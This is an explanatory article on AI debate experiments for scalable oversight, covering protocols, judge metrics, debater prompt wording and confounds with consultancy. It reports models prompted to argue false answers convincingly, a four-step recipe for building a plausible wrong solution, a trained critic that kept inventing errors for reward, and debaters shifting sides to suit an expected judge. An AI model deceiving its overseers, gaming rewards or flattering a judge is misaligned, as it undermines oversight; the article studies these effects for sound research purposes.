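# How debater prompts and small question sets limit what AI debate experiments can show

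## How a debate experiment works and what it measures

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions the supervisor could not settle alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which answer is correct. The method is part of scalable oversight, a field that aims to keep supervision accurate once AI systems know more, or reason better, than the people supervising them. A debate experiment tests the method on a small scale. Researchers take questions whose answers they already know, have two language models argue over them, and count how often the judge picks the correct answer.

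In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through a debate game, because people cannot always judge a system's answers directly. A person can train a system by showing it what to do or, if the task is too hard to demonstrate, by rating what it does. Some answers are too hard even to rate, because the person cannot find the flaw in them. Another AI system could point out the flaw, but the person may be unable to tell whether it is real, and the same problem arises with each further objection. In the proposed game, two agents state their answers and take turns making short statements, then a judge picks the winner. One agent's win is the other's loss. Developers would train the agents by self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. Irving and colleagues compared this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot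 tell whether a champion program's move is good but can count the score after two such programs have finished a game.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. In the analogy, the judge is a fast algorithm, one that runs in polynomial time. It can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify, by checking answers directly, but judging debates lets it settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in a version of Go with a cap on the number of moves. The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, and experiments are needed to test whether real models and real judges come close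 to this ideal.

### One debate, step by step

In an invented example, the question is why Mara, a character in a short story set in a lighthouse, rows to the mainland at night. The right answer is that she is fetching a doctor, and the wrong answer is that she is selling the lamp oil. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) set out a procedure that later experiments borrowed. Applied to this question, it would work as follows.

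The researchers give the story to two copies of the same model and withhold it from the judge. They assign one copy the doctor as its answer and the other the lamp oil. Each copy also receives written instructions, called a debater prompt, which contain the rules, its assigned answer and the transcript so far. The two prompts are nearly identical apart from the assigned answer.

In the first round, both debaters write at the same time, so neither can see the other's opening. Each may reason in a private scratchpad before writing an argument of at most 150 words. The doctor's advocate quotes a line about Mara's brother coughing through the night, and the oil's advocate quotes a line in which Mara counts the cans. A software tool checks every quotation against the story and marks it verified or unverified. In the next two rounds, the debaters can answer each other. The doctor's advocate quotes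 a later passage where the cans are still in the storeroom. The oil's advocate replies that no doctor appears in the story, a claim the judge cannot check.

The judge then reads the transcript, along with a judge prompt that includes advice to trust only verified quotations, and picks an answer. An answer of the doctor scores 1 and an answer of the lamp oil scores 0. Because model judges tend to favour the debater in a particular position, Khan and colleagues had them judge each debate twice, with the order of the debaters swapped.

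In the original proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may agree, so nobody has to lie. Here, one debater must defend the lamp oil. Irving and colleagues also fixed the sides in their first test. They justified this by arguing that if the honest agent can beat any liar, then honesty is the winning strategy, and an agent trained to play optimally would become honest.

Some experiments ask human judges to do more than choose an answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges gave a probability for each answer and decided when to end the debate. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability assigned to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. The best possible score is 0, and a judge who puts 80% on the right answer after two extra rounds scores about −0.42.

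### What the judge would do without debate

A judge who is right 76 times in 100 after debate might have done as well with less help, or with none. Under direct question answering, the judge sees only the question and the two answers and must choose. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that this baseline separates what the debate taught the judge from what the judge already knew. Their own experiment instead compared each judge's opinions before and after the debate. For a question like Mara's, prior knowledge should help very little. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges began within five points of even odds in 91% of debates. Prior knowledge may help a model judge more, since the story may have been in its training data.

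Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single AI, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge decides whether to accept it. In most versions, the judge may ask the consultant questions. Researchers assign the consultant the right answer half the time, so in the other half of the sessions the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model may learn only to sound right. They also doubled the consultant's length limit, which gave the judge as much argument per round as two debaters would.

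In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it chooses. This makes the baseline harder to beat, because a capable model usually chooses the right answer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the strongest model chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task.

Another variant, used by Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, isolates the value of rebuttal. The judge sees a case for each answer side by side, written by consultants who never saw each other's arguments. Any advantage of debate over this "double consultancy" must come from the debaters' replies to each other.

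### Scores and the protocol effect

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the right answer. For consultancy, researchers average accuracy over sessions where the consultant is assigned the right answer and sessions where the consultant is assigned the wrong one. Suppose a judge believes 90% of consultants who argue for the right answer and 70% of those who argue for the wrong one. The judge is then correct in only 30% of the wrong-answer sessions, so accuracy is (0.90 + 0.30) / 2, or 60%. A judge who believed every consultant would score 50%.

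The protocol effect is the difference between two such scores on the same questions:

protocol effect = score under debate − score under the comparison protocol

The questions have to match across protocols, since otherwise one protocol might have drawn the easier ones. The size and even the sign of debate's effect depend on the baseline. Suppose the judge is right 76% of the time after debate, 70% with no help, and 60% after consultancy with an assigned side. Debate is then worth 16 points over consultancy and 6 over direct question answering. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses its own side. Suppose it chooses correctly 85% of the time, and the judge is still right 90% of the time when the consultant argues for the correct answer and 30% of the time when it argues for the wrong one. Accuracy is then 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.30, or 81%, and the protocol effect of debate is minus 5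 points.

The last figure suggests a defect in the score. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) considers a hypothetical protocol in which the judge believes whatever the AI chooses to argue. With today's fairly truthful models, such a judge would be very accurate but provide no oversight. The paper proposes measuring how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth, calculated as the logarithm of the judge's belief in a truthful AI minus the logarithm of its belief in a lying one. Beliefs of 0.8 and 0.6 give a difference of about 0.29. When two copies of a model debate simultaneously, this measure is equivalent to scoring the judge, so the objection applies mainly to the baselines and therefore to the protocol effect.

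Accuracy has a separate weakness where judges mark single answers as correct or incorrect and most of the answers are of one kind. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a format of this sort. One model proposes its own solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge rules on the solution. (By "Direct QA" they mean something different from the baseline above: a model solving the task from scratch, as a gauge of difficulty.) They scored the judge by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each verdict,

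F1 = 2 × (times the judge gave the verdict rightly) / (times the judge gave it + times it was true)

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for "correct" and the F1 for "incorrect". Suppose 80 of 100 proposed solutions are correct. A judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 80% and has caught no errors. Its two F1 scores are 0.89 and 0, and its macro-F1 is 0.44. Another judge accepts 64 of the 80 correct solutions and rejects 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Its accuracy is also 80%, but its F1 scores are 0.86 and 0.62, for a macro-F1 of 0.74.

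Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found a second formula in use that is also called macro-F1. It averages precision and recall before combining them, and its result can differ by as much as 0.5 from that of the formula given here, which they recommend. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, points out that macro-F1 still shifts with the mix of correct and wrong solutions. If the second judge had 50 of each and judged each kind as accurately as before, its macro-F1 would rise from 0.74 to 0.80.

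### Hidden text and prompted roles

Mara's question is hard for the judge only because the judge cannot read the story. This arrangement, called information asymmetry, is a substitute for debaters more capable than the judge. Irving and colleagues wanted such debaters but could not yet build them, so they used debaters that knew more than the judge. In their first test, the debaters saw a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the four or six pixels they revealed. Michael and colleagues applied the idea to fiction and limited quotations so that the judge saw at most about 1.8% of an average story per round.

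Hiding text from the judge makes the judge's handicap easy to control, but it also means the debaters have to supply evidence the judge lacks. The line about the coughing brother, for example, helps the judge even if no one refutes anything. A gain over direct question answering may therefore come more from the quotations than from the debaters arguing against each other. With this in mind, Kenton and colleagues chose nine tasks for their 2024 study. Three had a hidden article, and the other six relied on a gap in ability between debaters and judges. Carro and colleagues hid no text and showed arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 to non-expert people and weaker models.

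Most debate experiments also depart from the proposal by being inference-only, meaning that researchers prompt existing models to debate and do not train them to do so. Arnesen and colleagues are an exception. They trained a small model on debates against itself, with the judge's confidence as the reward. In the proposal, debaters learn how to argue through training, because a debater that argues badly loses, and over many games it comes to do whatever wins. An inference-only experiment has no such pressure, so the debater prompt has to get a model to try to win, to defend the lamp oil after reading about the doctor, and to attack the other side's case.

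The theoretical guarantees apply to debaters that have finished learning, so Kenton and colleagues described their 2024 results as a proxy for what training would produce. They also noted that developers had already tuned the models used as debaters to be honest, which may handicap the debater assigned the wrong answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their benchmark's results hold only as far as current models can imitate honest and dishonest behaviour when instructed to.

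*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence on how much a prompt matters after training. The researchers trained one Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as a fixed judge. They tried two prompts for the critic. One asked it to confirm correct solutions and object only to material flaws, and the other asked for the strongest evidence against the solution. The critic received more reward when the judge rejected the solution, and by the end of training it was equally adversarial and nitpicking under either prompt. Solvers told to give wrong answers also learned to ignore that instruction. However, a critic told to mislead a deliberately weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training. The study covers one model on one kind of task, but it suggests that reward can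 remove differences in behaviour caused by prompt wording that would remain in an inference-only experiment.

An inference-only experiment measures a protocol's effect under one set of prompts and on one set of questions. Treating that effect as a fact about debate assumes that it would hold with other prompts and other questions. When Michael and colleagues replaced human debaters with GPT-4, they found no difference between debate and consultancy, but they acknowledged that they might not have optimised the prompt enough to draw out the model's ability. The null result could be due to debate itself or to the prompt, and a positive result is open to the same doubt.

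The other inference is that a result on the questions tested will hold for questions in general. Khan and colleagues took their questions from science-fiction stories and described their findings as evidence "in one domain". Debate may help a judge work out why a character in a story took a boat without helping the judge find a bug in a program.

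## What a debater prompt specifies and how its wording reaches the verdict

Researchers write a debater prompt as a template and fill in the details of each debate. Khan and colleagues published their template in full. Kenton and colleagues adapted it for their nine tasks, and Carro and colleagues' 2026 prompts still contain some of its sentences word for word. A quirk in the template's wording could therefore affect all three experiments.

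### The parts of the template

In the lighthouse example, the model arguing for the lamp oil would first read that it is an expert debater whose goal is to persuade the judge, in a tone that is "scholarly yet assertive". These lines could affect how hard the model tries and how sure it sounds. If asked to explain the story, the model might offer the lamp oil as one possible interpretation, but if told to win, it is more likely to present the lamp oil as the only one. A judge who cannot read the story has few ways to tell whether a confident argument is also a strong one.

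The prompt labels one answer as the model's own and the other as the opponent's, and includes a request for the model to restate its position. Khan and colleagues wrote the reply themselves, in the model's name, so the conversation already contains a promise to argue for the lamp oil before the story appears. Kenton and colleagues dropped the separate turns for simplicity and replaced the promise with a sentence telling the model that it has confirmed its side.

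The template also contains rules of evidence and a list of judging criteria. Debaters must put quotations in tags so that the checking tool can find them, and should point out when the opponent offers none. According to the criteria, debaters earn points for new arguments and for exposing misleading quotations, and lose them for repetition. The judge's prompt has no points system, only an instruction to choose the answer most likely to be correct, so the criteria serve purely to steer the debaters.

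Before each argument, the model reasons in private, and the prompt's advice for this step changes with the round. In the first round, the model considers what the judge needs to know about the story. In the second, it lists the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument, and in the third, it lists the opponent's criticisms and plans a reply. Khan and colleagues found that without this advice, debaters often repeated themselves or argued for their own side without addressing the opponent's. Much of the rebuttal that debate relies on therefore depended on a few lines of the prompt.

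The word limit matters because model judges tend to favour longer arguments, even when those arguments are worse. When Khan and colleagues ran a tournament with targets of 100, 200 and 300 words, the longer arguments won more often. A written limit alone does not control length, because some models follow it more closely than others. Claude 2.1 sometimes overshot by 70 words, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed close to the target. The researchers asked for 100 words and rejected arguments shorter than 70 or longer than 150.

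They also tested which parts of the prompt made a debater more persuasive. They removed the judging criteria, the reasoning steps and the pre-written promise, then put them back one by one. Debaters using the four resulting prompts argued against each other over 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. The researchers ranked them by Elo, a rating borrowed from chess in which the gap between two players predicts how often each will win:

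predicted win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A 100-point rating lead corresponds to winning 64% of the time. The reasoning steps raised the ratings of both Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. The promise clearly raised Claude 2.1's rating by making it concede less often, and the criteria helped it slightly but did not help GPT-4-Turbo. Other edits that worked on Claude models failed on GPT models, so the researchers tuned the prompt on both at once. A higher rating does not necessarily change judge accuracy, because a better prompt can strengthen the true and false sides equally.

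The three templates differ in ways that the word "debate" hides:

| Part of the prompt | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | Carro and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Scholarly, assertive, evidence-based | The same | "Logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric" |
| Fixing the side | Pre-written promise from the model | Statement that the model has confirmed its side | Assigned statement plus a wider stance to uphold |
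| Private reasoning | Yes, with advice for each round | Yes, with advice for each round | No instruction |
| Evidence | Checked quotations from the story | Checked passages where there is an article, "clear claims" elsewhere | No quotation rules |
| Length | 100-word target, 150-word ceiling | 150-word limit | 100-word limit |
| Conceding | No explicit ban for debaters | No explicit ban in the debater's opening turn | A ban, repeated every round |

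Consultants receive slightly different instructions from debaters. In the first two templates, theirs include a reminder of "how it is important not to concede" and advice that winning matters more than "absolute honesty". The standard debater's opening instructions contain neither, which is a problem when researchers compare the two protocols.

Adapting a template can also leave in wording that no longer applies. For tasks without an article, Kenton and colleagues removed the rules about passages, but the debater is still told that "a short paragraph and one passage" come to about 100 words. On tasks with an article, the consultant is reminded to point out when the opponent cites no passages, although a consultant has no opponent. These leftovers may be harmless, or they may lead a model to look for a passage or an opponent that doesn't exist.

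### Evidence and rebuttal

The wording of a debater prompt can affect a verdict only by changing what the judge reads. Errors by human judges give some idea of which changes matter. In the main test by Khan and colleagues, people chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates. The researchers read the transcripts of these debates and recorded one or more causes for each error. In 67% of the failures, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, often missing a line that would have settled the question. In 26%, it had not responded adequately to its opponent. In 25%, the judge had misread the debate or overlooked evidence.

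Most of these failures therefore began with the honest side's arguments. A debater's prompt includes instructions on choosing quotations and answering the opponent, so better or worse instructions might raise or lower accuracy even if the rules of debate stay the same.

The word "quote" in the original debater template caused problems for Kenton and colleagues. The template instructed debaters to support their points with quotes, inside tags marked "quote". On the story questions, models often copied something a character says, and on articles with no characters, they failed to extract anything. The researchers changed "quote" to "passage" in both the instructions and the tags.

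In Mara's story, the narrator's remark that the oil cans are still in the storeroom is strong evidence against the lamp oil, but it isn't dialogue. A debater that takes "quote" to mean dialogue would pass over it and might offer a vague line of conversation instead. A factual article might contain no dialogue, so the judge might see no source text and have to rely on the debaters' word. When Khan and colleagues took quotations away from their debaters, accuracy fell because the false side could lie more easily. With the old wording, debate might have looked weak on factual articles only because "quote" was ambiguous.

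Kenton and colleagues made the change while adapting the prompts and did not report how verdicts differed between the two words, so the size of the effect is unknown. The replacement was also incomplete, because the reasoning steps still include an instruction for the debater to select "the best quotes from the article".

Better debating would help less on some tasks. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about artificial logic problems in which their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose wrongly, and found that the judge's own logical errors accounted for 11 of them. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge failed to use the information. Instructing debaters to attack harder would not fix that. Twelve transcripts are too few to estimate a rate, but together with the human errors they suggest that the debater prompt matters most where the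 judge depends on the debaters for facts, and less where the judge cannot follow a sound argument.

### When the false side gives up

A debater produces a self-defeating argument when it admits or hints that its assigned answer is wrong. For example, a debater assigned the lamp oil might write that Mara's real concern seems to be her brother, though the oil could have played a part. The judge can then pick the opposing answer, the doctor, without weighing any evidence. Khan and colleagues found that debaters conceded far more often when assigned the false answer, sometimes despite an explicit instruction not to. They attributed this to the models having been trained to be honest.

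Concessions raise judge accuracy. Let c be the share of debates in which the false side concedes, and a the judge's accuracy in the rest. If the judge always notices a concession, then

observed accuracy = c + (1 − c) × a

Suppose the judge is right in 60% of the debates that both sides contest. If the false side concedes in 20% of all debates, observed accuracy is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60, or 68%. If a new prompt stops the concessions and the judge does equally well on the newly contested questions, accuracy falls to 60%, even though the new prompt gives debate a fairer test.

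The extra 8 points come from the debater's reluctance to argue for something false. A researcher could get the same information by asking the model which answer it thinks is right. Debate is meant for cases where asking is not enough, because the model may be trying to mislead or may not know the answer. A model trying to mislead would have no reason to concede, and one that did not know the answer could not tell when it should concede. Khan and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the false side always concedes and accuracy reaches 100%. The protocol would still be useless on a question where nobody, including the model, knew the answer.

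They came across a milder version while developing their prompts, when they tried giving the false side its own prompt with tips on how to deceive. Judge accuracy went up, but usually because debaters were admitting that they had the wrong answer. Telling a model that its side is false, or that it should deceive, seems to encourage the confession that the researcher wants to avoid.

This is one reason the researchers gave both debaters the same prompt. Identical instructions also give the judge no clue to which side is false, and they work on questions whose answers nobody knows. The researchers chose between prompts by how often debaters won, averaged over both sides, and ignored judge accuracy. A debater that concedes loses, which lowers its win rate, whereas choosing by accuracy would reward the prompt that produced the most concessions.

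Rewording a small part of the consultant prompt made the consultant concede on an extra 3% of questions. If these concessions all occur when the consultant has the wrong answer, and the judge would otherwise have been right in 30% of those sessions, they raise accuracy in wrong-answer sessions by 0.03 × 0.70, or 2.1 percentage points. Average consultancy accuracy then rises by about 1 point. That is small beside the 22-point gap that Khan and colleagues found between debate and consultancy with a GPT-4-Turbo judge, but it would matter if the gap were only 2 or 3 points.

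Their optional revision step, in which a second model criticised a draft and the debater rewrote it, made concessions more common. The critic could ask for evidence that did not exist, and a debater on the false side sometimes conceded in response. The researchers therefore repeated the assigned answer in the revision prompt, told the debater not to concede and allowed it to ignore criticism that would weaken its case. The false side was also more likely to mention "the critique" in its argument, which could reveal to the judge which side was false, so they discarded responses containing the word "critique". Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to revise an argument, and in those cases they used the unrevised version.

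The choice of questions also affects how often debaters concede. Khan and colleagues used long stories and paired each right answer with the wrong answer that human readers had found most tempting, so the debater defending the wrong answer could usually find some text to support it. A wrong answer in mathematics is harder to defend because it needs a proof with a mistake in it. Khan and colleagues found that debaters often conceded or pointed out their own planted errors on datasets such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and that rewording the prompt did not solve the problem.

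A small course project in 2024 had more success on MMLU's abstract algebra questions. GPT-4 conceded by default there, even with an instruction to keep to its assigned answer. The remedy was to build the false case in four steps:

1. Answer the question as well as possible.
2. List mistakes that could have led to the assigned answer, which the prompt describes as incorrect.
3. Choose one mistake and explain in detail how it would produce that answer.
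4. Write out a full solution containing the mistake, in the style of a confident student.

Self-defeating responses almost disappeared, probably because each step is a task the model can do honestly, such as explaining how a student might go wrong. But the second step works only if someone already knows which answer is false, and only the false side can use it, so the method breaks the rule of identical prompts. The method also produces only the opening of a debate, a convincing wrong solution that the debater must still defend once an opponent has found the mistake.

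### Keeping the two sides apart

A debater can obey a ban on conceding and still gradually shift its position towards the truth. Carro and colleagues anticipated this in their 2026 experiment, in which debaters argued over pairs of statements about science and technology. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned such flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that the government funded exploratory research, then lost interest after concluding that such flights were not viable.

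A debater assigned the false statement could concede that supersonic airliners existed and talk only about research funding, while its opponent talked about the ban. Both accounts might be largely accurate, and the judge would have to choose between two descriptions of the same history. The researchers worried that models tuned to be truthful would use such ambiguity to adopt the same position while appearing to disagree.

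They therefore added what they call an argumentation requirement. Each specific statement belongs to a general stance, and every argument must follow from that stance. The debater with the false statement has to argue as though nobody has built an aircraft that can reliably reach the speed of sound. It must keep to this view "even if it conflicts with your prior knowledge" and never assume the opposite. The requirement applies to both debaters and to consultants, and the prompt repeats it every round.

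Requiring a consistent story keeps the debaters in genuine disagreement but changes what they disagree about. The debater with the false stance must defend a much larger falsehood, which a judge who has heard of Concorde can reject at once. A judge who already doubts that supersonic aircraft exist may find the consistent story more convincing than a hedged one. The requirement could therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on the judge. Both debaters also read the clause about prior knowledge, but it will usually apply only to the one with the false stance, so it may signal to that debater that its side is wrong. The ban on conceding may keep the debater from saying so.

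### Arguing against the model's own view

A debater that neither concedes nor drifts may still argue less persuasively for an answer it would not give itself. An earlier experiment by much the same team, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), tested this on questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. The team first asked four models 300 questions, five times each. They took each model's most common answer to a question as its belief and checked it against a paraphrased version of the question. They kept the 145 questions on which every model stayed consistent.

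The four models then debated one another from both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. The researchers gave each model separate Elo ratings for arguing for and against its own view. All four had higher ratings when arguing for their own view, even though the debater prompts banned concessions and described winning as "the primary objective". Consultancy showed the same tendency.

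However, GPT-5-chat tended to prefer arguments that went against the debating model's own view. The researchers gave it pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's view and one against it, without saying which was which. It tended to rate the argument against the model's view as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opposing case more. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, though they doubt how far the comparison holds for AI systems.

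The judge's leanings offer a simpler explanation. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, Claude 3.5 Haiku ruled 24 times on each question, and on average 84.5% of its rulings favoured the same side, largely regardless of which model was arguing. If Haiku tended to share the debaters' views, then a model arguing for its own view was usually arguing for the judge's as well, and could win with the weaker argument. The researchers accept that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial part, but they did not measure them. The result is therefore weak evidence that models argue less well for positions they disbelieve, and somewhat better evidence that they win less often with them.

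The same experiment shows that a description of the judge can change which side a debater takes. Before some debates, the researchers let a model choose its side and described a judge whose personality conflicted with the model's view. One such judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. Models often abandoned their own view for the one the judge seemed likely to favour, but they rarely switched without the description. The actual judge had no such personality and was told to be objective.

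A debater with an assigned answer cannot switch sides, but it can still adapt its arguments to the judge it expects. Khan and colleagues' prompts described a judge who had not read the story. For tasks without an article, Kenton and colleagues' prompts described one who "may know less than you". A debater could take the second description as a reason to explain more carefully, or as a sign that a bluff might work.

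## When prompt wording is noise, a confound or part of the protocol

Rewording a prompt can raise or lower judge accuracy without changing the difference in accuracy between two protocols. That difference is a fair comparison of the protocols if the rewording affects both equally and researchers wrote both prompts equally well. The invented numbers below show what happens when either condition fails.

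### Common shifts, unequal shifts and confounds

Suppose researchers compare debate with consultancy using plainly written prompts. The judge is right 75% of the time after debate and 65% after consultancy, so the protocol effect is 10 percentage points. The researchers then rewrite both prompts more clearly.

If rewriting the prompts raises debate from 75% to 80% and consultancy from 65% to 70%, debate's advantage is still 10 points. Both scores rise by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes the change. This works only when the comparison protocol also has a prompt to rewrite. Direct question answering has no debater or consultant, so its score doesn't change. If that score is 70%, debate's advantage over it grows from 5 points to 10, with the same judge and the same questions.

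Now suppose the clearer prompts raise debate only to 76% but consultancy to 72%. The effect falls to 4 points. This unequal shift is an interaction, because the size of debate's benefit depends on the prompt. Its size is the change in the gap:

interaction = (76 − 72) − (75 − 65) = −6 points

Both 10 and 4 are correct for the prompts that produced them. The average, 7, describes neither.

A confound arises if the researchers give debate the clearer prompt and leave consultancy with the plain one. The gap is then 76 − 65, or 11 points. With clear prompts on both sides it would have been 4, so the other 7 come from consultancy's worse prompt. The four possible pairings give four different answers:

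| Debate prompt | Consultancy prompt | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 75% | 65% | 10 points |
| Clear | Clear | 76% | 72% | 4 points |
| Clear | Plain | 76% | 65% | 11 points |
| Plain | Clear | 75% | 72% | 3 points |

An experiment with one prompt per protocol produces a single row of this table, and its two scores can't show which row it is.

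Wording can also be noise, moving the gap up or down without tending to favour either protocol. Suppose five teams each write prompts for both protocols with equal care and find effects of 6, 9, 10, 12 and 13 points. The average is 10, and any one team may be off by a few points in either direction. If all five teams had worked harder on their debate prompts, the average could be wrong too, and adding more teams would not correct it. Testing more questions doesn't help in either case, because it only makes the estimate for one pair of prompts more precise, including whatever error those prompts introduce.

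Changes made to both debate and consultancy shift their scores unequally often enough that researchers can't assume the gap between them will stay the same. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each transcript several times and took the majority verdict. This raised accuracy by 4 points in debate and lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy, so the gap grew by about 4 points. Adding rounds narrowed the gap, because consultancy accuracy rose while debate accuracy held steady with a strong judge and fell with a weaker one. The researchers made both changes to both protocols, though neither change involved the wording of the debater prompt.

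### Why debaters and consultants need different prompts

Debaters and consultants have different tasks, so it is hard to avoid a confound simply by using one prompt for both protocols. A debater has to answer an opponent, while a consultant has no opponent and must answer the judge's questions. Khan and colleagues therefore gave debaters advice on rebuttal, but advised each consultant to answer the judge in whatever way best supported the consultant's side.

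Researchers could cut both prompts down to the instructions they share, but that would remove the advice on rebuttal. Without that advice, debaters often ignored each other, so the comparison would be fair in its wording but would test little actual debate.

The judge prompts also differ. The debate prompt includes a line identifying which debater is defending which answer, which Khan and colleagues found important. Their consultancy prompt lacks a line naming the consultant's answer and contains a leftover reference to "the debaters". A judge can probably work out the consultant's side from the arguments, so the effect may be tiny, but the only way to find out is to change the prompt and rerun the judge. The next section covers a two-by-two test of judge prompts.

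Matching the protocols on one feature tends to unmatch them on another, as Khan and colleagues' word limits show. Their earliest experiments with human judges had no limits, which left open the possibility that debate won because its transcripts were longer. From the sixth experiment, they allowed consultants 300 words per turn and debaters 150. Over three rounds, the totals are equal:

debate: 2 debaters × 3 rounds × 150 words = 900 words

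consultancy: 1 consultant × 3 rounds × 300 words = 900 words

The judge now reads up to 900 words arguing for the consultant's answer, but at most 450 for each answer in a debate. Each consultant turn is also twice as long as a debater's, and model judges favour longer arguments. When the consultant defends the lamp oil, the extra length may make a false case more convincing.

If turns were 150 words in both protocols, each speaker would have the same number of words, but the consultancy transcript would be half as long as the debate transcript. Debate might then win only because it gave the judge more evidence. Six consultancy rounds of 150 words would equalise both turn length and total length, but the judge would have more opportunities to ask questions, and extra rounds are known to help consultancy.

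Computation has the same problem. In the main tests, Khan and colleagues generated at least 16 candidates for each argument and used the one that a model rated most persuasive. They used the same procedure for debaters and consultants, but a three-round debate contains six arguments and a three-round consultancy contains three. At 16 candidates per argument, that makes 96 candidates for the debate and 48 for the consultancy.

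Which feature to match depends on the claim. If the claim is that hearing both sides helps a judge with limited time to read, the transcripts should be equally long. If the claim is that a second debater is worth the extra computation, the consultant should get as much computation as both debaters combined. Khan and colleagues' limits suit the claim about reading time better.

### Unequal tuning

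Two prompts can match in length and structure but differ in how much work went into them. Khan and colleagues used a fixed model judge to revise the prompts for both roles. They revised the debater prompts to raise the Elo rating from tournaments between versions, and the consultant prompts to raise the win rate, which is the share of sessions in which the judge accepts the consultant's answer, averaged over assignments to the right and wrong answers.

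The published record shows more work on debater prompts than on consultant prompts. It includes a test that added prompt components back one at a time for debaters, but no equivalent for consultants. During five weeks of trials with human judges, the researchers introduced a debater prompt in the third experiment to encourage more conflict, and another in the sixth. The fourth experiment had no consultancies. The researchers logged a new consultant prompt only in the seventh experiment, although they also used unspecified "new prompts" in the fifth.

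Khan and colleagues report that stopping concessions took a lot of iteration, particularly in consultancy. In the seventh experiment, consultants had 16 candidate arguments and debaters had 4, though debaters also had an extra step of critique and revision. By the final test, both roles used the best of 16. The record has too little detail to show that the two roles received equal effort, or to measure any difference.

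Neglecting the consultancy baseline could make debate look worse than it is. Khan and colleagues found that judge accuracy rose when debaters were more persuasive but fell when consultants were. They varied persuasiveness mainly by choosing among more candidate arguments, so applying this result to more persuasive prompts is an inference.

Some of the fall in consultancy follows from the arithmetic. Let a be the share of right-answer consultants the judge believes, and b the share of wrong-answer consultants the judge believes. Then

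win rate = (a + b) / 2

accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2 = a + 0.5 − win rate

Since a cannot exceed 1, accuracy cannot exceed 1.5 minus the win rate. In the earlier example, the judge believes 90% of right-answer consultants and 70% of wrong-answer ones, so the win rate is 80%. At that win rate, no judge could be more than 70% accurate.

Debate has no such ceiling. When two copies of a model debate each other, one wins whenever the other loses, so their average win rate is 50% however accurate the judge is. Tuning both roles to be persuasive therefore tends to lower the consultancy score but not the debate score. If the consultants were tuned less than the debaters, consultancy accuracy was probably higher than it would have been with equal tuning, and the measured gap understates debate's advantage over equally persuasive consultants.

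The usual suspicion would be right if a better consultant prompt meant one that helps the judge more. Such a prompt might ask the consultant to quote passages that count against its own answer, which would raise consultancy accuracy and narrow the gap with debate. Khan and colleagues weren't looking for a prompt like that. "Equal tuning" is ambiguous unless researchers say what they tuned each prompt to achieve.

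One difference in wording can be partly checked against their results. When judges read a finished transcript, only the consultant's prompt had included the advice that winning matters more than absolute honesty. In the interactive version, where a human judge could question the debaters, the debaters' prompt contained the same advice. Human judges did better with debate than with consultancy in both versions. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the protocols were equally good, was 0.001 for the finished transcripts and 0.048 for the interactive version.

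The honesty line is therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage of debate. The check is imperfect because consultants still had a separate reminder not to concede, and the human questioning also changed the task. The weaker p-value is not evidence that the gap shrank, since p-values also depend on the amount of data.

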